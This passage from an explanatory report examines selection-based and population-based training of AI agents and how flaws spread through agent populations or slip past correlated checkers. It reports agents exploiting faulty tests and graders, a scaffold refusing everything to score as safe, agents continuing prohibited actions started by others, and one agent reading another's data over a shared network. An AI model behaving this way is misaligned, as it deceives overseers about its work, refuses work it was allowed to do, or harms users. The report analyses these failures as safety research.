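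Later systems choose parents differently. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates how productive an agent's whole line of descent is likely to be. This method can favour an agent with a weak score as a parent if its descendants do well, but it would also favour one whose descendants excel at exploiting a faulty test.

### Niches with a separate safety score

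Zhang and colleagues suggested that such programs also select for safety. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) did this with scaffolds, the code that organises several language-model agents into a team. It started with seven human-designed scaffolds, and in each of 20 generations a language model wrote ten new ones by altering or combining existing ones. Each scaffold received one score for ability and another for safety, the latter based on its answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful responses.

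The program groups scaffolds with similar names and code into niches. Within each niche, it draws parents from the Pareto front, the scaffolds that no other member beats on one score without doing worse on the other. The grouping doesn't depend on behavior, so two scaffolds with similar code share a niche even if one behaves much more dangerously.

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety gain of 79.4 per cent over three runs, each with a different ability test. They do not state the baseline, but the figure matches the average relative gain over the safest original scaffold, which scored 40.8 per cent. The three selected scaffolds scored 86.0, 84.4 and 49.2 per cent, so the average gain was about 32 percentage points, but one run gained only 8.4 points.

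The selected scaffolds were not always as capable as the originals. On a reading test, the selected scaffold scored 62.0, compared with 78.0 for the best original. The other two selected scaffolds scored a few points above the best originals on their ability tests, but one of them lost about ten points on a separate helpfulness test. Another scaffold reached 95.2 per cent for safety largely by refusing to answer, and its helpfulness score fell to 49.6. Rosser and Foerster excluded scaffolds like this when choosing the best. Developers can also use the program to search for unsafe scaffolds and find weaknesses before release.

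Selection for ability evidently doesn't always erode safety. When the researchers selected for ability alone, safety rose slightly, unlike in Shao and colleagues' test of AFlow.

### Penalty, second objective or filter

A developer can subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour from an agent's score, treat safety as a second objective, as Rosser and Foerster did, or filter out unsafe agents before any are copied. The table shows the results of all three methods for four invented agents. The penalty is 0.5 or 2 points for each percentage point of tasks in which an agent behaves unsafely, and the filter removes agents that do so in more than 5 per cent of tasks.

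| Agent | Score | Unsafe tasks | Score with penalty of 0.5 | Score with penalty of 2 | On the Pareto front | Passes the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 20% | 80 | 50 | Yes | No |
| Q | 80 | 2% | 79 | 76 | Yes | Yes |
| R | 70 | 0% | 70 | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| S | 60 | 10% | 55 | 40 | No | No |

An unsafe agent can remain a parent despite a penalty if its score is high enough. P still ranks first with the smaller penalty. Even with the larger one, a 30-point shortcut, like the spreadsheet trick in Zeng and colleagues' study, would offset the points lost for unsafe behaviour in 15 per cent of tasks.

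Fitness sharing can also cancel a penalty. Suppose that Q and R behave alike, while P and S each resemble no other agent. Under the larger penalty, sharing lowers Q's score from 76 to 38 and R's from 70 to 35, so the two unsafe agents, P (50) and S (40), rank highest.

With a second objective, P is always a possible parent, however dangerous it is, because no other agent scores higher. Separate niches extend this protection to agents that do poorly on both objectives. If S were alone in its niche, it would be on that niche's Pareto front even though it is worse than Q on both. A second objective preserves a range of compromises for the developer to choose from, but some of these may be unsafe.

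Only the filter is designed to keep every unsafe agent from becoming a parent, and it can exclude only those its test detects. An agent that is unsafe in 10 per cent of tasks has about a 39 per cent chance of staying within the 5 per cent limit in a test of 20 tasks, and about a 1 per cent chance in a test of 200. If the archive keeps every agent that has passed once, an unsafe agent that passes by chance remains there for the rest of the run, so the program should test parents again before copying them. Judging agents by their worst results instead of their average would make any of the three approaches stricter.

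A filter also has drawbacks. It removes unsafe agents that might have had safe and capable descendants. It does not reward agents for being safer than the limit requires, which is how most of So and colleagues' tested versions ended up one deletion away from losing their protection. It would admit a scaffold that refuses everything, unless the developer also sets a minimum for helpfulness. It also cannot undo harm that an agent does during the test.

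The filter and the second objective work well together. The program can first exclude agents above the limit, then form niches from the rest and choose parents by both ability and safety. The order matters because a niche formed before filtering may contain only unsafe agents. The developer can still store the excluded agents for study as long as the program never copies them.

This arrangement also depends on agents being unable to change the filter. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not edit the rules for the archive or for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that later systems such as Hyperagents let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that no agent can modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest. That part would be a natural place for the filter.

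## Population-based training of game players, robots and language models

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AgentBreeder change the code around a language model whose weights stay fixed, whereas population-based training changes the weights too. Each member of the population learns by gradient training, and the program occasionally replaces a weak member with a copy of a strong one. Since 2017, researchers have used this method to train game players, language models, simulated robot hands and a vision network for self-driving cars. They have measured ability in detail, sometimes including that of the weakest member, but only the vision experiment selected for anything close to a safety requirement.

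### The 2017 algorithm

Training settings such as the learning rate strongly affect how well a neural network learns, and the best values change during training. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed adjusting them within a single run. Each member starts with its own random weights and settings. For game players, the usual version repeats four steps:

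1. The member trains for one to ten million steps.
2. The program scores it by its average reward in its last ten games.
3. If the score is in the bottom 20 per cent, the program replaces the member's weights and settings with those of a random member of the top 20 per cent.
4. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and training continues.

If scores follow a normal distribution and all members reach step 3 together, the selection intensity is about 0.56. A member of the top group gains one extra copy on average, no matter how high its score is. In another version, the program compares a member with another chosen at random and copies the other only if a statistical test shows that the other is better.

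Mutation here changes settings but not weights, so a new copy at first behaves just like its parent. The two diverge only as training continues, whereas in Eigen's model an error damages a copy at once. Jaderberg and colleagues still found that, even late in training on Atari games, some changes led to a sharp drop in score compared with the parent.

With 40 agents on 15 three-dimensional tasks, population-based training raised the best agent's average score from 93 to 106 per cent of human performance. Small populations gained less. On Ms. Pac-Man, the best of 80 agents scored 9,001 with copying and 6,506 without, while the best of 10 scored about the same either way (5,509 with copying and 5,635 without). Jaderberg and colleagues concluded that populations of ten or fewer can get stuck because they have too little diversity, and that 20 to 40 members are enough for consistent gains.

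Family trees for two runs, one with Atari players and one with image generators, show that all the final members of each run descended from a single initial member, although some other lines survived for a long time.

### Game players that train one another

In a competitive game, the population also supplies teammates and opponents. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to steal each other's flag. The program matched agents of similar skill so that the outcome of each game was uncertain enough for the agents to learn from.

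It is hard to tell from a win or loss which of thousands of actions helped. Each agent therefore had its own internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. Gradient training maximised these rewards, while the outer program selected agents for winning and mutated their rewards, which changed what they learned to seek. Selection favoured reward schemes that led to wins, but it could not select against undesirable behaviour that a scheme also encouraged if that behaviour had no effect on winning.

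Pairs of trained agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of experienced human players. Two professional game testers practised for twelve hours against one fixed pair of agents and won only a quarter of their games.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's player for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from specialist opponents. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes a "league" with three kinds of agent:

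- Main agents trained against themselves and all past players in the league.
- Main exploiters trained against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters trained against all past players, to find weaknesses in the league as a whole.

During AlphaStar's training, each agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league. These copies stayed as opponents, so a main agent that forgot how to beat an old strategy would lose to it again. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players.

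The league separated the agents that supplied variety from the agent meant for use. An exploiter could be narrow or strange because its job was to expose a weakness, not to play well in general. The program could also store a copy of an exploiter and then reset the exploiter to its starting network, which kept oddities from building up from one version to the next. A developer of tool-using agents could divide roles in the same way, but an exploiter trained to make another agent fail might be dangerous and would need strict isolation.

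### Robot hands and pedestrian detection

*DexPBT* (Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues, 2023) trained simulated robot arms with four-fingered hands to grasp, throw and turn objects. The program ranks the agents after every 20 million steps. The top 30 per cent continue unchanged, the middle 40 per cent keep their weights but receive mutated settings, and the bottom 30 per cent become mutated copies of top agents. When settings mutate, each has a 20 per cent chance of being multiplied or divided by a random factor between 1.1 and 1.5. If scores are normally distributed, the selection intensity is about 0.70, somewhat higher than under the 2017 rule.

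Two delays protect diversity. The program copies nothing during the first 200 million steps, so that descendants of one agent with a lucky start don't fill the population. After a mutation, an agent has 50 million steps to adapt before the program evaluates it again.

On the hardest one-armed task, none of eight independently trained agents reached the required precision of one centimetre, but a population of eight did. Larger populations did better. Only the population of 32 produced settings that gave more weight to distant rewards, and its best agent was also more careful, sometimes putting the object back on the table to turn it before picking it up again. This took longer but reduced the risk of dropping the object. A large population can therefore produce rare cautious variants as well as rare reckless ones, although the paper shows only one run of each size.

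In other respects the agents were not cautious. The selection score measured successful moves and precision but not strain on the robot, and Petrenko and colleagues warn that such aggressive control could damage real equipment. Gradient training did penalize fast joint movement, but the program mutated five rewards for task progress and not this penalty. In the best agent of one two-armed run, all five rewards had risen by 10 to 50 per cent, which reduced the penalty's relative weight. One agent can't show that selection caused this, but selecting only for success would be expected to favour such a change.

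Waymo, which runs driverless cars, made a safety requirement part of the selection. *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars* (Chen, 2019) describes Waymo's joint experiment with DeepMind on a network that draws boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo and DeepMind wanted to keep recall, the share of pedestrians that the network finds, above 99 per cent while reducing false alarms. Population-based training cut false alarms by 24 per cent compared with a hand-tuned network, in half the training time.

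Even a direct measure like this one is an average, so two networks could each detect 99 per cent of pedestrians while one misses people at random and the other misses nearly everyone in a wheelchair. The cars also rely on several other networks and methods, so a miss by one network need not cause an accident.

Waymo's engineers noticed that the program favoured networks that were ahead at the moment and eliminated those that would have improved later. They responded with niches and fitness sharing, but Chen reports no separate results for either, so their contribution to the improvement is unknown. Doulazmi and colleagues later addressed the same problem with groups evolving at different speeds.

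### A stricter rule for language models

Population-based training is harder with language models. Thorough tests take a lot of compute, so developers use short ones with noisy scores. Changing a setting can also alter the time per training step by orders of magnitude, so it is unfair to compare learners after the same number of steps. Xu and colleagues therefore compare each learner's score with the scores the others had reached after the same running time.

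In their system, the six best of eight learners always continue unchanged. For the other two, the decision depends on how far they trail the best learner:

- The program replaces a learner if it trails by more than one standard deviation of the eight scores and by more than 5 per cent of the best score.
- If the gap is smaller, the program changes only the learner's settings, provided that the gap exceeds a tenth of a standard deviation and 2 per cent of the best score.
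- If the gap is smaller still, the learner continues unchanged.

Suppose the best learner scores 78, the worst scores 75, and the standard deviation is 1. The 3-point gap is below the 3.9-point limit for replacement, so the worst learner keeps its weights and gets new settings. Under the 2017 rule or the DexPBT rule, the program would replace a bottom-ranked learner however small the gap.

Only the 5 per cent limit matters for the lowest scorer. A standard deviation can't exceed half the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so the lowest scorer always trails the highest by about two standard deviations or more.

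Xu and colleagues made replacement rarer because luck strongly affects short tests and frequent copying reduces diversity. Luck probably still causes some replacements under the stricter rule. Their puzzle test had 229 tasks with two attempts each. If eight equally good learners solved 78 per cent of tasks and all attempts were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. The best and worst scores would then differ by an average of 5.5 points, more than the limit of about 4. The real noise is smaller because all learners attempt the same tasks, some of which nearly every learner solves or fails.

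A learner must also run for at least 30 minutes before the program can change it, and for at least another 40 minutes after each change.

### What copying and mutation each contributed

Xu and colleagues tested the method on Enigmata, a collection of 35 kinds of puzzle, using a model with 4 billion weights. They compared independent learners, a population with copying but no mutation, and the full method. Each setup had eight learners and 66 hours of training time per learner. One set of runs started from carefully tuned settings and the other from plausible but poor ones, including a learning rate twice as high and looser limits on how far each update could move the model.

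The table gives test accuracy in per cent over the last fifth of training. "Highest" and "lowest" refer to the learners ranked first and last on the validation tasks, not on the test.

| Start and method | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, independent | 75.40 | 78.00 | 73.03 |
| Tuned, copying only | 77.73 | 77.76 | 77.54 |
| Tuned, copying and mutation | 77.59 | 78.12 | 77.03 |
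| Poor, independent | 40.87 | 45.86 | 26.70 |
| Poor, copying only | 70.07 | 70.47 | 69.68 |
| Poor, copying and mutation | 76.40 | 76.74 | 75.79 |

Starting from poor settings, the independent learners improved at first and then lost most of their gains. Copying alone closed 29 points of the 36-point gap between them and the full method, because a collapsing learner could restart from one that was still working. But copying left all the learners with the same bad settings. Mutation let the population move away from those settings, which added 6 more points. By the end, the median learning rate had fallen to about a quarter of its starting value, and the population did slightly better than independent learners that had started with tuned settings.

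From the tuned start, mutation made no clear difference. The average was 0.14 points lower with mutation, a smaller gap than the 0.8-point change Xu and colleagues saw when they repeated another experiment with a new random seed. This pattern is expected under the moving-optimum model, since variation helps most when a population is far from the best settings.

Good settings explain only part of the population's gain over independent learners. Xu and colleagues tested this on Nemotron, NVIDIA's mixture of science, mathematics, programming and instruction-following tasks. They combined a population's final settings into one fixed set and trained eight new learners with it. These learners did better than the original independent ones but worse than the population. The rest of the gain must come from inherited weights, changes to the settings during training, or both.

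Nemotron also shows what mutation does to the lower tail when nothing removes the failures:

| Method on Nemotron | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, same settings | 49.28 | 56.81 | 44.48 |
| Settings mutated once at the start, no copying | 45.89 | 60.01 | 36.69 |
| Settings mutated during training, no copying | 52.19 | 57.00 | 38.57 |
| Copying and mutation | 60.57 | 62.03 | 60.85 |

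Mutating the settings once at the start raised the top-ranked learner's accuracy by 3 points but lowered the bottom-ranked learner's by 8. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to directly measuring the trade-off between finding better variants and producing worse ones. But each method had only eight learners, so chance may have played a large part. On AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps, the same kind of mutation raised the bottom-ranked learner's success rate on the normal test from 65.1 to 66.7 per cent but lowered the top-ranked learner's.

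Copying narrowed the range of learners' scores much more consistently. In a comparison on Nemotron with a 9-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of the learners' scores fell from 3.4 to 0.6 points, and their average rose from 55.0 to 63.8.

### One lineage and its unmeasured flaws

Copying therefore kept the weakest learners closer to the others in ability. But Xu and colleagues did not measure any safety property, and copying could have left all the learners with the same hidden flaw.

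The eight-learner Enigmata run included 82 replacements, about ten per learner. If the program had chosen at random which learner to replace and which to copy, any two learners at the end would have had about a 5 per cent chance of descending from different starting learners. (Each replacement gives one of the 28 possible pairs the same ancestry, and (27/28)⁸² is about 0.05.) Selection would normally lower that chance, although the program can sometimes copy an older saved version.

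Suppose each learner has a 2 per cent chance of picking up a hidden flaw early in training, and the flaw doesn't affect its score. With eight independent learners, there is a 15 per cent chance that at least one has the flaw, but almost no chance that all of them do. If all eight descend from one of those early learners, there is a 2 per cent chance that they all have it. The average number of flawed learners is the same in both cases. But copying can leave the developer with no unflawed learner to deploy instead, and comparing the learners would then not reveal the flaw.

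A flaw that raises a model's score is more likely to spread. Before these experiments, Xu and colleagues repaired several faults in Enigmata's puzzles and graders. About half the boards for one sliding puzzle were unsolvable, so a model could earn about half the points by always answering "no solution". In two number games, the grader accepted arithmetic operations that the rules did not allow.

The final scores don't show what happened earlier in training. On Gaia2, a simulated personal assistant that handles email, calendars and files, validation tests were about 1.1 hours apart. A learner that began to misuse its tools could continue until the next test, and even then the program would react only if the learner's score had fallen. The apps were simulated, so nobody was at risk.

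A follow-up study could reuse these runs at little expense because the program keeps a record of every version it has tested on the validation tasks. Researchers could give the stored AppWorld versions the trap tasks from So and colleagues, in which the agent's notes contain another person's login, and check whether misuse of the login spread from parent to copy.

### Teachers, students and mutated weights

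A population can also create its own training tasks. In *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026), the population consists of teachers that write programming problems and students that solve them. All members share one frozen model with 7 billion weights, and each has its own adapter, a small set of additional trainable weights.

A student earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses half a point for a wrong one, or a full point if it ignores the required format. A teacher's reward for a valid problem is the share of the student's attempts that fail, so a problem solved in a quarter of attempts earns 0.75. But the teacher earns nothing if every attempt fails, which removes the incentive to set impossible problems. It loses 1 point for an invalid problem.

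The researchers compared this arrangement with a single model that writes problems for itself. The single model's problems soon became too easy. After 100 training steps, they included a program that only multiplied a number by three. In the population, the teachers' programs became more complex over time.

Every ten steps, the program replaces the lowest-ranked quarter of the teachers and of the students. Unlike the 2017 algorithm, it mutates weights directly. It may add noise to them, delete a random part of what the adapter has learned, or combine two parents. One method extrapolates beyond the second parent, along the line from the first. A new copy can therefore behave differently before any further training.

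Creus Castanyer and colleagues first tested whether altered copies could regain their parents' reward. All eight kinds of change they used passed within about 20 steps. The test resembles Lehman's proposal for safer mutations, but it covered only reward, so a change could pass even if it erased a safeguard. The program ranks the population every ten steps, so some copies may face selection before they recover.

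The next table gives average scores over ten programming and mathematics tests. The last column combines the lowest score by any member on each test, so it may not match any single member's average.

| Setup | Teachers | Students | Lowest scores combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 42.3 | 42.3 | – |
| 1 teacher, 1 student | 44.9 | 45.4 | – |
| 4 teachers, 4 students | 44.9 | 45.5 | 43.6 |
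| 8 teachers, 8 students, half the training | 42.6 | 42.5 | 40.4 |

One teacher and one student achieved the whole gain in average score, so the gain came from separating the roles and not from a larger population. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also consider this separation the main cause. With four of each, even the combined lowest scores beat the single model's average. With eight of each, they did not, but those members had trained for only 100 steps instead of 200, and the lowest of 16 scores tends to be lower than the lowest of 8 by chance. The study measured no safety property either.

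In the paper's experiments, the members of the population shared one frozen model, so training eight adapters took only 1.31 times as long as training one, and training sixteen took 1.81 times as long. Expense has so far helped to keep populations of language models small. If adapters remove that limit, developers can produce many more altered copies on the same hardware. This matters for safety because rare faults will then appear sooner.

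### Published use by leading laboratories

DeepMind's game players and Waymo's vision network are the clearest published cases of large AI companies using population-based training. Waymo also built the method into its technical infrastructure so that researchers across the company could use it, and had applied it to many models by July 2019.

Less has been published about population-based training of language models. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the method had "seen little use" in post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. Their study is evidence that researchers at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University are investigating the method, but not that any released model depends on it. Companies can also use a method without publishing it, so these papers can't establish how common it is.

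## When varied agents are safer than identical ones

When training ends, a developer can deploy many copies of the best agent or several different members of the population. Every copy will share any flaw that the tests missed. A varied group is more likely to include a flawed agent, but its agents are less likely to all be flawed. The safer choice depends on how many agents have to fail to cause serious harm, and on whether different agents fail independently.

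### The same average, different risks

If 100 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of carrying a serious flaw, one will be flawed on average, whether the agents are identical or varied. If they are identical copies, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 have the flaw and a 99 per cent chance that none does. If their flaws are independent, the chance that at least one agent is flawed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, but the chance that five or more are flawed is only about 0.3 per cent, and the chance that most are is practically zero.

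Most real groups fall somewhere between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' flaws, which is 0 if the flaws are independent and 1 if the two agents always have the flaw together. For n agents that each have the flaw with probability p, the variance of the number of flawed agents is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Because ρ is multiplied by n − 1, even a weak correlation matters in a large group. Among 100 agents, a correlation of 0.1 makes the variance almost 11 times as large as it would be under independence.

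| Correlation | Standard deviation of the number flawed | At least one flawed | More than half flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 63% | Practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 21% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 7% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 9.9 | 1% | 1% |

The variance formula determines only the second column. For intermediate correlations, the last two columns also depend on the assumption that the flaw rate varies between groups according to a beta distribution, a common model for an uncertain probability.

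Whether varied agents are safer than identical ones depends on how the damage grows with the number of flawed agents. If each flawed agent loses only its own user's files, the expected damage is the same however correlated the agents' flaws are. Variety increases the expected damage if one flawed agent is enough to cause nearly all of it, and reduces it if serious harm requires many agents to fail at once.

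### When one bad agent is enough

Suppose all 100 agents can read a company's customer records, and any flawed agent will publish them. Once the records are public, a second flawed agent adds little harm. The chance of a leak is 63 per cent with independent agents and 1 per cent with copies. To match the copies, each independent agent would need a flaw probability of about 0.01 per cent, a hundred times lower. The developer would also have to test every agent separately, which would cost much more.

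Restricting access also helps. If only five of the independent agents can read the records, the chance of a leak falls to about 5 per cent.

### When many agents must fail

Now suppose that 100 agents answer calls to an emergency line, which can cope as long as half of them keep working. The flaw makes an agent stop working on a certain date. If the agents are copies, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all stop and the line fails. The risk of the line failing is practically zero if the agents are independent, and about 0.5 per cent if the correlation between them is 0.4.

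Variety can also help when agents check one another, because harm then requires several of them to miss the same problem. If two agents review every proposed deletion and either can block it, a harmful deletion goes through only if both miss it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two reviewers miss harmful deletions. If each misses 5 per cent, both miss 0.25 per cent when their errors are independent, 2 per cent when the correlation is 0.36, and 5 per cent when they are identical.

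Independent reviewers also raise more false alarms than identical ones, because one mistaken objection is enough to stop safe work. If ten independent reviewers each wrongly object to 2 per cent of safe deletions, together they block about 18 per cent, while ten copies of one such reviewer block 2 per cent.

A developer can combine the two approaches by using copies of one thoroughly tested agent to do the work and a varied set of agents to check it. A checker that can only approve or object can't publish records, so a flawed checker does less harm than a flawed worker. But the benefit of varied checkers depends on how independent their errors are.

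### Programs written separately

Engineers faced this question long before AI agents. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer accepts the majority's answer. The best-known test of whether such programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

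Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs ran on a million random cases. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 127 times expected if the failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed together. Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle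 between them is 180 degrees.

Failures can coincide like this even when the programmers have no contact, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that 1 per cent of cases are hard, and that each program fails on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each program then fails on one case in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one case in a million, but they do so on one in 10,000.

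Knight and Leveson noted that they had tested only one small problem. They concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than it would be if its versions failed independently, but not that it was useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it.

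In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several developers, writing in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the agents made the same geometric error, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

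Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three deciding by majority. More than half of the single-program average came from one program with 10,469 failures, which the other two members of a group could outvote. But the worst groups failed 419 times, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three members share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied 224 programming problems and 12 language models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 per cent of the possible gain. Varying the prompt style made hardly any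 difference. Agents that differ only in their prompts, as in some selection-based training, may therefore provide little independence, although the study compared only three general styles and no evolved prompts.

The failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. That is a bad sign for safety, because dangerous situations are often unusual.

### Language models share mistakes

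Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain.

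Shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer.

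Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent voters a panel is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

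Even a correct average correlation can be misleading, because it describes pairs rather than the whole group. For example, the failures of three checkers might depend on two coin tosses. Checker A fails if the first coin lands heads, B fails if the second does, and C fails if the two coins match. Each pair of checkers is uncorrelated, but all three fail together one time in four, whenever both coins land heads. If the three were independent, they would all fail together one time in eight. If C instead failed when the coins differed, each pair would still be uncorrelated, but the three would never all fail together.

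Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and measures it with 67 models. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted that all would fail on 2.3 per cent. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap suggests that a developer should count how often all the checkers fail together instead of calculating it from pairwise correlations.

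Choosing checkers from different model families may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates, which varied widely, also mattered. In the deletion example, reducing each reviewer's error rate from 5 to 3 per cent would help more than lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26.

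These experiments measured wrong answers, not harmful actions, and the correlation could be higher or lower for dangerous flaws. Testing can seldom settle this when failures are very rare. If two agents each fail on one task in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same task about once in 100 million tasks. A million tests would probably reveal no joint failures, even if they were ten times as common as that. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli made the same objection to assuming independence in life-critical software.

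### Descendants of one base model

Members of a language-model population start from the same base model, so they usually have more in common than models from different companies. The teachers and students in Creus Castanyer et al., for instance, all used one frozen model. Mutating a member's learning rate or prompt may not fix flaws inherited from the base model.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this inheritance with prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They gave each of 75 small base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. Two models from the same base failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.81 for models whose bases had been trained separately on the same data. Sharing a base therefore mattered even when the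 training data and methods were identical. The largest models had only 1 billion weights, and members of a real population may differ by more than the order of their training examples.

Related models also tend to share other weaknesses. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two base models on each other's instruction data and tested them for 32 biases in judgement, such as being swayed by how a question is worded. Their patterns of bias depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that inheritance goes only from parent to child. A flaw that arises in one member after the population splits does not reach its siblings unless the program copies that member.

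A population can therefore have both shared and independent flaws. Suppose the base model has a 0.5 per cent chance of a serious flaw, which all 100 descendants would inherit, and each descendant has a further 0.5 per cent chance of acquiring one independently. Each agent's total risk is still about 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one agent is flawed is 40 per cent, and the chance that all of them are is 0.5 per cent. The correlation between any two agents is about 0.5. For that correlation, the beta model used in the table gives only a 5 per cent chance of at least one flawed agent.

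These descendants would be a poor choice for the customer records, where one flaw is enough to cause harm, and would only halve the risk for the emergency line. An equally accurate checker built on a different base model would probably be more independent than another member of the same population, although the studies of different model families suggest that the gain may be small.

### Spread by imitation

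Agents that start out independent can still fail together if they copy one another's behaviour after deployment. One agent might find a harmful shortcut and describe it in a shared file, and others might follow it even if they could not have found it themselves. This is not selection-based training, because no program copies the first agent's weights, but it can spread a behaviour through a group in much the same way.

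*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying et al., 2026) adapts an epidemic model to this process. The model separates how often a harmful strategy first appears from how readily other agents adopt it. A first appearance becomes more likely as the group does more work, just as a rare fault becomes more likely as training produces more altered copies.

What happens next depends on the average number of agents that each affected agent influences:

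R₀ = d × q

Here d is the number of agents that receive the strategy from an affected agent before something stops or corrects it, and q is the probability that a recipient adopts it. If R₀ is below 1, the strategy reaches an average of 1/(1 − R₀) agents, including the first, before it dies out. If R₀ is above 1, the strategy can spread to a large part of the group. Preventing most first appearances is therefore not enough if the remaining few can spread widely.

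Wu and colleagues tested how readily agents adopt such behaviour in 20 simulated workplace tasks. Agents built on four models did harm in 0 to 5 per cent of cases on normal tasks, but in 40 to 95 per cent when they took over work in which another agent had already begun a prohibited action. The latter rates were 5 to 45 points higher than when someone asked the agents directly to do the same harm. With only 20 tasks in each condition, the true rate on normal tasks could differ considerably from the measured one. The results support the idea that agents that rarely start harmful actions may still often continue them. They do not show that the behaviour spreads from agent to agent, because the researchers created the harmful work deliberately and did not test whether agents would pass the behaviour on.

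Variety can slow the spread if the agents differ in how easily others influence them. Differences that don't affect adoption won't slow it. Suppose each affected agent reaches four others. If each of those has a 40 per cent chance of adopting the strategy, R₀ is 1.6 and a large outbreak is possible. If half the agents never adopt it and the rest still have a 40 per cent chance, R₀ falls to 0.8 and an outbreak reaches five agents on average. Copies of a single agent that never adopts the strategy would be safer still.

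Developers can also reduce d by cutting off routes between agents. Wu and colleagues found that one widely available testing tool put agents in separate containers but connected them to the same network by default, so one agent could read another's data. Disabling the network closed that route. Routes between workers and checkers are harder to close because a checker has to read at least part of the work. A worker's harmful plan could then influence the checker, and previously independent errors could become correlated during the check.

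## Measuring and limiting the worst behaviour

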